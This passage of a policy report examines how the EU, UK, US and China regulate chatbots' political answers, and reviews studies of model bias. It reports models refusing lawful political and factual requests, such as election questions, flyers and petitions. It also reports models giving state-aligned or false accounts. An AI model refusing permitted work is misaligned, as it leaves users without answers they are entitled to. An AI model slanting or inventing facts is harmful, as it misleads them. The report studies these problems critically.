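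The Commission warned that it might impose interim measures if X made no "meaningful adjustments" to its service, according to Gazette.ie's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. The Commission's July list records no such measures. On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the proceedings began, Vergnolle still described the outcome as pending. Indonesia's block, by contrast, began and ended within 22 days. The Commission's slower procedure gives X more chances to defend itself and keeps Grok available to people who use it lawfully, but it gave little immediate help to the people in the images.

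The case is also politically difficult. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration to reduce enforcement of the DSA. Law360 reports in *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* that the United States has announced it will join X's attempt to overturn the €120 million fine.

### Which chatbots the British law covers

The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services within its scope to assess the risk of illegal content and take steps against it. Political content can be illegal if, for example, it stirs up racial hatred, encourages terrorism or is part of a foreign interference operation. The act does not require a chatbot to be balanced about Brexit or accurate about a party's record.

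The act covers chatbots that search the internet or let users share content with one another, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). It does not cover chatbots that write their own answers without a live search and have no sharing function.

Suppose two chatbots write the same leaflet inciting violence against a religious minority, but only one can search the web. Only that chatbot's provider has duties under the act, although the leaflet is equally dangerous in both cases. A provider might take its chatbot out of scope by removing the search function, which could make its answers on current events less accurate.

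This gap affected the British inquiry into Grok. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 after what it called "deeply concerning reports" of undressed images, as Indonesia Tribune reported. But it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. In October, Ofcom warned X that it still had serious concerns about the removal of illegal hate and terrorist content, although X had become faster at responding, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). That warning was about X's moderation in general, not what Grok writes.

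The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government the power to close the gap. On 8 December 2026 it opened a consultation on which services to include and what to require of them. The proposals cover chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also lists coding tools. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027. The government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year, and the gap will remain until they take effect.

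According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, providers newly covered by the act would have to assess the risk of illegal output and act on the results. Ofcom could fine a company that failed to do so up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. That percentage is higher than the DSA's, but the duty covers fewer kinds of harm.

Many speech offences depend on what the speaker intended. For a post by an automated account, the relevant intent under the existing act is that of the person who may be assumed to control the account. In a private conversation with a chatbot, that person could be the company that runs the service or the user who wrote the prompt. The regulations will have to address this so that providers know which answers count as illegal.

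### Flexibility, vagueness and lawful speech

Risk duties adapt well to new products. EU lawmakers finished the DSA before ChatGPT's release, yet the Commission has applied it to ChatGPT and Grok without an amendment. Risk duties also let companies concentrate on the most urgent danger, such as false voting information shortly before an election. A fixed set of test questions may omit that danger until someone adds it.

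But the same flexibility lets a company overlook a problem. X left Grok out of its reports for years, and a formal decision on whether it was allowed to may come long after the harm. Outsiders also cannot compare providers without a common test. One company might report errors in 2 percent of its answers about elections and another in 5 percent, only because the second used harder test questions. China's test has serious faults, but providers know the published minimum before they launch.

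Critics, including US officials, argue that these duties encourage companies to remove lawful speech. The argument is strongest for "negative effects on civic discourse", because the phrase can cover lawful opinions and has no clear limit. A possible fine of 6 percent of turnover gives providers more reason to over-block.

The DSA contains some protection against this. It treats harm to freedom of expression as a systemic risk, so a provider that refuses lawful political questions has to assess the effect of those refusals. EU law also prohibits general duties to monitor what users post, although it is less clear how this applies to text a provider's own model writes. These protections have had little testing. None of the three fines the Commission had imposed by July 2026 was for blocking too much.

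Microsoft's handling of Copilot is some circumstantial evidence for the critics' view. The Commission's list records that on 17 May 2024, shortly before the European elections, it requested information about the risks of Bing's generative AI features, including false information that could mislead voters. That same month, Microsoft apparently added the blocking layer for election questions that Stanusch and colleagues detected. The timing does not prove that the request caused the change, and Microsoft also had its reputation to protect. Blocking was a quick way to reduce wrong answers, but it also stopped Copilot from giving correct ones.

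The EU could reduce this problem by requiring providers of designated chatbots to publish how often their chatbots refuse a common set of lawful election questions. This would borrow the idea behind China's must-answer test without prescribing the content of the answers. It would also give auditors a figure to compare from year to year, which they now lack.

The British proposals put less pressure on providers to block lawful opinions, because they concern only illegal content. Even so, a provider would need to judge quickly whether an answer amounts to incitement, and a filter set cautiously could also block a historian's question about extremist propaganda.

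## Political neutrality conditions in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from punishing most speech for its viewpoint. Courts would almost certainly strike down a federal law that dictated which political questions chatbots must refuse or which account of history they must give. But the government can choose what it buys, and it can act against companies that deceive their customers. Since July 2025, the Trump administration has used federal purchasing to demand political neutrality from AI companies. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, proposed using the law against deception for a similar purpose.

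### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models developed under two principles:

- Truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
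- Ideological neutrality. A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order leaves private sales alone, on the ground that Washington should be wary of regulating how commercial models work.

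The executive order's examples all show bias in one political direction. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images, and another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people. The order also lists ideas it regards as part of DEI, such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Vendors can tell from this what the administration dislikes, but not how a neutral model should answer a student who asks whether systemic racism explains differences in wealth.

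Vendors can meet the neutrality principle partly through disclosure, for example by showing agencies the system prompt or evaluation results. In theory, a company could therefore sell the government a conservative or progressive model, as long as users could see the slant and the model was factually accurate.

### What vendors must document

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, 120 days to write guidance for agencies. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December, three weeks late. The guidance covers any language model an agency buys, however the agency uses it. It exempts national security systems and AI that a contractor uses incidentally in its own work. For free open-source models, it recommends only that agencies make their own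 checks.

The guidance contains no test questions and no pass mark, so agencies have to judge neutrality largely from documents. In every request for bids, agencies must ask for four things: the acceptable use policy; a summary "card" on the model, system or data; guides for users; and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Most developers already publish the first three, but these documents may reveal little about a model's politics. An acceptable use policy, for example, mainly lists what customers may not do with the product.

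An agency that wants more evidence, for example because the public will use the model, can also ask about:

- training steps and system prompts that affect how the model handles disputed or incomplete information
- the kinds of output that filters restrict
- the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests
- training or development outside the United States, and changes made to comply with another government's rules
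- filters, prompts or fine-tuning that a reseller has added

Under the item on other governments' rules, a company might have to tell a US agency that it had fine-tuned a model to pass China's tests or blocked election questions to satisfy the European Commission.

### From a complaint to termination

Complaints can go to the vendor or the agency, and a general email inbox is enough for the vendor to receive them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to give their staff a process for reporting outputs that violate the principles. The Department of Energy (2026) explained the requirements to its purchasing staff in a May 2026 acquisition letter.

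An employee might report that a purchased chatbot gives only the critics' arguments when asked about voter identification laws. If the agency agrees that this violates the contract, the vendor gets a "reasonable period to cure" the fault. Neither the order nor the guidance gives a number of days, so a vendor cannot tell whether it would have time to retrain the model. If the vendor refuses to correct the fault, the agency can terminate the contract for default and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

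Vought also tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment. This label supports contract termination and may add to a vendor's legal risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), advises vendors to check the new clauses for this risk. One possible source is the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly misstates its compliance with a material requirement.

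These sanctions are mild compared with China's, because a vendor that loses a contract can still sell the same model to everyone else. The order gives no one a right they can enforce against the government in court, so a citizen who gets a slanted answer from an agency's chatbot cannot sue under it. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

It is unclear how strictly agencies will apply the principles. In *GSA's Grok Agreement Invites Chaos, Bias, and National Security Risks*, the advocacy group Public Citizen objected to the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, letting agencies order Grok through March 2027. The group says the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had repeatedly told senators that Grok violated the executive order. The agreement predates the December guidance, so it is weak evidence of how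 agencies use the new clauses. But it suggests that the order alone did not keep a model out of government.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC's proposed policy statement would apply to any company that markets AI, not just federal contractors. In December 2025 Trump ordered the agency to explain how federal law applies when states require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) announced the proposal on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote.

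Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The law firm ZwillGen breaks the Commission's argument into steps:

1. AI companies lead customers to believe, through explicit claims and the nature of the product, that their systems aim for the best possible output.
2. Customers rely on this and seldom check the answers.
3. A company that steers its system towards another objective intentionally produces worse output, and so may be deceiving them.
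4. Federal law therefore overrides state laws that require such steering.

The Commission's main example of such a state law is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission also names public pressure over politically sensitive outputs and a developer's own policy preferences as possible motives for steering. In *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters that even training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses might break the law.

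The theory is easiest to apply to factual questions. A developer that secretly trains its model to inflate the share of American engineers who are women misleads users who ask for that figure. The theory is much harder to apply when a manager asks a chatbot which of two qualified applicants to hire. There may be no single best answer, so it is difficult to show that a safeguard against discrimination made the answer worse.

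The proposal excuses ordinary hallucinations (unintended false statements by a model) as technical limitations. It also exempts cybersecurity measures and limits on speech that the First Amendment does not protect. A company can avoid liability for other steering by disclosing it, but the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) warns that the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent, and that a sentence "buried in terms of service" might not be enough.

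Comments on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July 2026. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal on 31 August, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Adoption would not make it a binding rule. A policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, as the law firm BCLP points out, so the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a company had violated Section 5.

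### First Amendment objections

Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), filed some of the most detailed objections. They argue that developers have no unaltered model to return to, because a model that has had only its initial training is of little use for most tasks, and every later step to make it useful involves choosing which answers to prefer. They consider those choices editorial judgements like a newspaper's. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. The court added that it was "no job for government" to decide the right balance of private expression.

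They imagine an agency applying the same policy to the press. It would announce that newspapers implicitly promise the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or carry a permanent disclaimer. Few people would accept that as consumer protection.

The groups also object that the proposal is one-sided, since it warns against correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'" but gives no matching examples from the right. A later Commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. But the groups concede that the purchasing order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys for itself.

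TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, argues more narrowly that the FTC has mostly avoided conflict with the First Amendment by generally limiting its deception cases to commercial speech, such as advertising. An advertisement for a chatbot is commercial speech, but the chatbot's answer about immigration usually isn't.

The libertarian Cato Institute shares the FTC's concern that state rules against AI discrimination could violate free speech, but questions the agency's authority and the scope of its response. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) also filed comments centred on how the First Amendment limits AI regulation. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) notes that the First Amendment protects some uses of AI but not others, which makes one rule for all outputs hard to defend.

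The Commission has apparently not published a reply to these comments, but the proposal contains a partial one. The offence would be misleading customers about the product, and a company could keep its slant if it disclosed the slant. This argument is persuasive where the company has made a specific promise. If a provider advertises a chatbot with "no political filtering" and secretly filters its answers, the FTC can compare the promise with the product. Even the three advocacy groups accept that the agency may pursue specific false statements that cause concrete commercial harm.

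The reply is much weaker where the company has only implied the promise. The FTC would then have to decide the best answer to a political question before it could find that the company had departed from it. Disclosure doesn't fully solve this, because the agency would still have to decide which companies need a disclaimer.

Companies may also adjust their models to please officials, even without enforcement. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, agrees that chatbots have historically leaned liberal, but warns that political pressure to make them more conservative would also damage public trust.

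### How companies test even-handedness

A vendor can offer its own bias tests as evidence under the purchasing rules. OpenAI and Anthropic published their methods in late 2025.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an automated test of how ChatGPT handles political conversations. The test used about 500 prompts, with five differently slanted questions on each of 100 topics. A question on immigration, for example, might be worded neutrally, or as a committed liberal or conservative would put it. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reported that the topics came from US party platforms and cultural debates, and that GPT-5 reduced bias by 30 percent.

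OpenAI graded the answers on five kinds of bias. The technology site The Decoder reported that GPT-5 generally stayed neutral on balanced or mildly slanted questions. Emotionally charged questions sometimes led it to offer personal opinions, present an issue from one side or amplify the user's rhetoric. Strongly liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly conservative ones, though the gap appeared smaller than in earlier models.

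Anthropic compares answers to pairs of prompts that take opposite sides. Its November 2025 test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*. The company's own model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader. It judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether each acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. Anthropic published these scores for even-handedness:

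| Model | Pairs rated even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The top four are too close for the order to mean much, especially since one of them was also the grader. These figures do not apply to the newer models both companies have since released. OpenAI's 30 percent and Anthropic's percentages also measure different things, so a federal buyer cannot use them to rank the two companies' products. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that political bias has no agreed definition.

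### What a paired test can miss

eWeek's *Anthropic* describes a pair of prompts on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. One asks the model to argue that the law strengthens healthcare, and the other asks for the opposite case. Suppose a model writes three detailed paragraphs in favour of the law. For the case against, it writes only that the law is controversial and that critics have raised several concerns. Nothing in that second answer is partisan, but the user asked for an argument and didn't get one, so the pair should fail.

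Whether it fails depends on the grader. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most about Llama 4, so its low score may partly reflect how strictly Claude grades evasive answers.

A model could also write two equally polished essays on the health law and invent the statistics in both. The pair would look even-handed, because the test compares the answers with each other rather than with the facts. A model that writes balanced essays on request may still slant its answer to a simple question, such as how many people gained insurance under the law.

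Paired testing works best where informed people disagree about values or predictions, and works badly where one side is wrong about a documented fact. For example, a model that argued equally well that Joe Biden won the 2020 election and that Donald Trump did would score well on a paired test but violate the executive order's truth-seeking principle.

### The America.gov chatbot

On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a website where a chatbot uses official government sources to answer questions. It runs on Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok. Reporters quickly asked it about claims that Trump disputes, and for about a day the answers changed repeatedly. The table draws on Weissert (2026), *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, for the Associated Press, and Lotz (2026), *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, for Axios.

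| Time | Who asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, around the launch | Associated Press | The chatbot answered that widespread fraud had not changed the 2020 result |
| 29 September, while Trump was still speaking | Associated Press | It declined "political questions", including whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies |
| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | Lotz | It declined to discuss the 2020 result, the attack on the Capitol and Barack Obama's birthplace |
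| 30 September | Lotz's colleague in Arkansas | It answered that Biden had won |
| 30 September, by the time the article appeared | Lotz | It answered all three questions again |

The refusals were therefore not universal, and at least for Lotz they were not permanent. They also did not cover every subject on which the record contradicts the president. On 30 September the chatbot still rejected his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

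Nobody outside the project has established why the answers changed. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information, and the GSA did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the site's restrictions. Two headlines claimed more than the evidence supports. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press report said the White House had made the chatbot stop answering, and *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) called the chatbot censored.

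Former federal technology official David Nesting gave Lotz innocent explanations. A question about 2020 may be close to what the model treats as too political, so chance decides whether it answers. Gemini and Grok may handle the same question differently, or the site may repeat a stored answer, which it can do for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an AI evaluation foundation, also thought chance could be the cause, but said the restrictions might be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

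Several users received refusals saying, in almost the same words, that the chatbot does not provide "political commentary", so it was probably following a written instruction. The refusals don't show who wrote the instruction, whether it was there from the start, or whether anyone meant it to protect the president. A developer might add the same instruction to keep a passport and benefits service out of arguments about candidates.

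Even with an innocent motive, the instruction would be hard to apply neutrally. Who won the 2020 presidential election, where Obama was born and whether the House impeached Trump all have documented answers, and these questions seem political mainly because politicians dispute the answers. If a chatbot avoids every fact that a politician disputes, any politician can keep a fact out of its answers by disputing it. A chatbot that answers all such questions will contradict some politicians far more often than others, and the supporters of those politicians may see that as bias.

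Official sources do not always settle the matter either. When the Associated Press asked about the Pentagon, the chatbot called it the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had signed an order to rebrand the department as the Department of War. Either name could strike some users as partisan.

The executive order does not clearly settle whether the refusals were acceptable. Its truth-seeking principle requires truthful answers to factual questions, and a refusal is not a false answer, though it does little for historical accuracy. The American rules do not limit refusals, as China's must-answer questions do. All the remedies in the US guidance are against vendors. If Google or xAI had built in the refusals, an agency could demand a correction and eventually end the contract. If a federal official wrote the instruction, the vendor may not have broken its contract, and the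 order gives the public no way to challenge the instruction in court.

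## What tests of deployed models show

Reporters noticed the refusals on America.gov because they happened to ask about the 2020 election. Several research groups have tested models more systematically by giving many of them the same political requests and comparing the answers. The results are good evidence of how the models answer users, but much weaker evidence that a particular law causes those answers.

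### Requests to criticise governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models from six companies. Meta created the Board to review its content decisions and funds it through a trust, but had no role in this research.

In March 2026 the Board sent each model seven kinds of request. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion, and two for material that justified or satirized violence. Each request named one of ten jurisdictions and one of four targets there, such as the head of state or the government as a whole. Five repetitions of each request produced 13,524 usable answers in total.

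Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (the restrictive group). The other five jurisdictions, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or hardly enforce them (the permissive group). The models refused 34 percent of requests for critical material about the restrictive group and 14 percent about the permissive group. After adjusting for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, with a wide confidence interval of 2.75 to 27.1.

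The gap did not extend to the other requests. For both groups, models declined to give an opinion 41 percent of the time and refused over 90 percent of the violent requests. So the models were not simply more cautious about every request to do with restrictive states.

The average also hides large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for critical material in eight of the ten:

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
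|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive states. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Some of the more detailed figures are doubtful because the Oversight Board contradicts itself. It writes that Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests, but its table on Taiwan lists a refusal rate of 25 percent for that model.

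The pattern is clearest in the flyers. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Some of its refusals included a claim that it never targets political leaders. Gemini 3 Pro refused all five flyers against Cambodia's king and four of five against Thailand's, usually citing laws against insulting the monarch, even though the requests came from Australia, where those laws do not apply.

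The models did not consistently follow foreign law either. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote all five flyers against President Erdoğan, although Turkey prosecutes people for insulting him. As the Board points out, a model's stated reason for a refusal is also poor evidence of what caused it.

When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive states than in permissive ones. Of the 232 explanations for that advice in restrictive states, 57 percent mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent of the 145 for permissive states. Much of the advice may therefore reflect concern for the user's safety rather than support for the government. That explanation fits DeepSeek's models less well. DeepSeek-V3 gave a favourable answer about China's authorities all 60 times it answered. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable to the authorities in 84 percent of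 its answers on China but only 2 percent of those on Turkey.

The Board tested the models only in English and through cloud services rather than consumer apps. Someone using the Claude or Gemini app might get different answers, and the companies have since released newer models.

### The same request in three settings

A flyer against Xi and a flyer against King Charles differ in the law that applies, but also in the kind of power each man holds and in what the training data contains about him. Liu and colleagues reduced these other differences by keeping the request the same and changing only the place names and the word for the government.

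The researchers wrote 216 political requests on 18 policy topics, from pensions to rules for online speech. Each request had three versions, one set in Chinese cities, one in cities in a foreign democracy, and one in invented towns. Half asked for help organising other people, for example for a petition or strike, and half asked for help with research or writing that one person would do alone. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. Everything requested was peaceful and lawful.

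| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Changing a request's setting from abroad to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. Kimi, for instance, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the petition was set in Chinese cities, it withheld the plan and pointed the user to official channels.

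The second comparison tests whether the Chinese models follow a pattern that earlier research found on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models refused 59.7 percent of requests to organise others and 32.6 percent of the rest, a difference of 27.1 points. Opposing the government raised the refusal rate by only 15.0 points. Even among requests that supported the government, the rate rose from 23.6 to 53.7 percent when the user wanted to organise people. For apolitical events such as a charity book drive, organising made a difference of 8 points.

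The models did not stop at collective action, however. They refused 42 percent of the requests that opposed government policy without organising anyone. They could usually tell the difference, because when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify such requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four models labelled 95 percent correctly. (The fourth refused to classify some of the requests.)

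In Chinese, organising had almost the same effect (29.2 points), but the gap between China and abroad shrank to about 20 points, partly because the models more often avoided the task without openly refusing, for example by recommending official channels. Such answers made up 23 percent of the Chinese-language responses and 2 percent of the English ones. Liu and colleagues also found that rewording a request often overcame a refusal.

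### Chinese models and others

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. They took the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused far more often than the rest:

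| Model | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five models from outside China | 0% to 2.8% |

Some answers were worse than a refusal because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for models from outside China. Two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were within that range at about 8 percent. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

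Seven of the nine models in the table date from 2023, so it is a poor guide to current products. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 newer models with 50 factual claims critical of China, for example that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. For ten models, compliance was less than 10 percentage points lower than with other political material. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the claims about China (83 percent) than with ordinary ones (70 percent). *InfoOps Bench* attributes part of the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models to political censorship rather than caution about propaganda.

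Qiu and colleagues audited DeepSeek-R1 on 646 topics in February and March 2025, soon after its release, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Answers that left out a topic's key terms were most common on legal institutions, politics and history. The researchers found no such answers on environmental or technological topics, even though Chinese authorities had censored articles on those too.

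### Differences between languages

Taiwan's status suits a language comparison because Chinese and English texts often describe it differently. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in both languages. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's self-government and avoid phrases such as "province of China". Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and did most of the scoring, so the test partly measures agreement with one side of the dispute.

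DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and only one in English. Ko suggests that its developer may have tuned the English answers to promote Beijing's position abroad, but concedes that this is speculative. Ko reports the difference as statistically significant (p = 0.046), the only such result for a single model. But that p-value comes from an approximation that works badly when only four answers differ. An exact version of the same test gives 0.125, which is not significant by the usual standard.

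Ko's headline count of 15 out of 17 models with language bias is also too high. In the paper's table, five models had the same score and passed the same questions in both languages, so the count should be 12. Two of those five, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini, passed every question, while DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max failed every question, so consistency across languages does not indicate accuracy.

Larger tests gave the opposite result to Ko's test of DeepSeek. Pan and Xu found that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, although the difference between Chinese and foreign models was larger. A much bigger study looked at what models wrote when they did not refuse.

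### Fewer refusals, more official accounts

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine open-weight models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. The 200 main images covered ten subjects, including Xinjiang, Tibet and the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Across 21,708 trials, the researchers recorded refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning answers that advance the Chinese government's account. One model described tanks on the avenue beside Tiananmen Square as a "military parade".

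Such framing appeared in 16.0 percent of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9 percent of answers to English ones, and it was more common in Chinese for every model. It was most common when the prompt named the subject, such as the Hong Kong activist Agnes Chow, without including an image. In those trials, the models followed the official account in 36.5 percent of responses and refused to answer in 25.0 percent.

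The most important result for regulators concerns four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen:

| Model | Refusals | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Counting only refusals would suggest that Qwen had become more open. In this study, a keyword search for refusals caught less than 5 percent of the state-aligned answers. A fluent official account also gives users no sign that something is missing, as a refusal would, so they may not know to look elsewhere.

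The increase may have several causes. The newer models are somewhat larger, and their typical answers are about four times as long, which leaves more room for a sentence that favours the government. Yang and colleagues used another AI model as the main judge, and it caught only 44 percent of the cases that a panel of human experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher. However, the experts often disagreed about what counted as state-aligned.

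### Why these comparisons cannot isolate the law

Chinese law requires providers to restrict political content, and Chinese models refuse more questions about Chinese politics than American models do. A comparison by country can't isolate the effect of the law, because the two groups also differ in their training data, their customers and the choices their developers made.

Test results also depend heavily on which models the researchers pick. Liu and colleagues found that the gap between Chinese and US models was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But when they reassigned the "Chinese" and "US" labels among the eight models in every possible way, 24 percent of the assignments gave a difference at least that large. Leaving out two permissive US models eliminated the effect.

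Pan and Xu tried to rule out other explanations in three ways, and each helps a little:

- They compared languages. If Chinese training text were the whole explanation, the choice of language should matter more than the model's origin, and it mattered less. But a model can carry what it learned from Chinese text into its English answers.
- They looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller there, so poor technology is unlikely to explain it. But censorship also removes the most sensitive events from the Chinese internet, so training data could produce the same pattern.
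- They compared release dates. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model from before the Interim Measures, refused least. But it is a single model, and its academic origins may also have made it more open.

Pan and Xu still think regulation may be an important factor, and say plainly that they have not shown causation.

The case for training data as a rival explanation has become stronger. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports an experiment from the *Nature* study on state media. The researchers trained an older Meta model further on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. After this training, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of cases. When the researchers compared languages, four American models gave the more favourable answer in Chinese 68.8 to 88.2 percent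 of the time. Chinese law did not require the American developers to make their models answer this way, but Chinese control of the media may have influenced the answers.

Company choices matter too. Google made both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash under the same laws, yet one refused 30 percent of the Board's requests about restrictive states and the other refused none. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures. They found that Chinese models aimed at users in China differed from those aimed at users abroad. Both kinds of developer answer to the Chinese government, so the law alone cannot explain the difference.

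Testing one model with matched requests removes the differences between companies. It provides the best evidence so far that a reference to China itself affects a model's responses, but it doesn't establish who or what made the model sensitive. The US models in the study by Liu and colleagues refused 22.9 percent of requests set in China and none of those set abroad, and nobody has shown that a Chinese legal duty caused this. Suzor, a member of the Oversight Board, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by companies, without deliberate censorship, could explain many of the effects the Board found.

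A stronger test would compare one provider's models shortly before and after a legal change, alongside models from providers the change did not affect. Until someone does this, the studies can show that a Chinese chatbot withholds information about the Hong Kong protests, but not how much it would withhold without the Interim Measures.

### Liability and needless refusals

There is a simple economic argument that content laws make companies refuse too much. Suppose a provider believes that an answer has a probability $p$ of being prohibited. Giving a prohibited answer costs the provider $L$ in fines or lost business, and refusing a lawful question costs it $B$ in annoyed users. Refusing is cheaper when

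$$pL > (1-p)B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{B}{L+B}.$$

If $L$ is 100 and $B$ is 1, the provider does best to refuse any question with more than about a 1 percent chance of leading to a prohibited answer. Most of those refusals will be unnecessary, but the harm falls on users, who rarely know what a fuller answer would have contained.

The 42 percent refusal rate for mere opposition to government policy fits this argument, particularly since the models could distinguish such requests from attempts to organise people. But it does not prove the argument, because Liu and colleagues cannot rule out two other causes. The refusals could result from the training data, or from safety training on related subjects that may have made the models more likely to refuse political requests in general.

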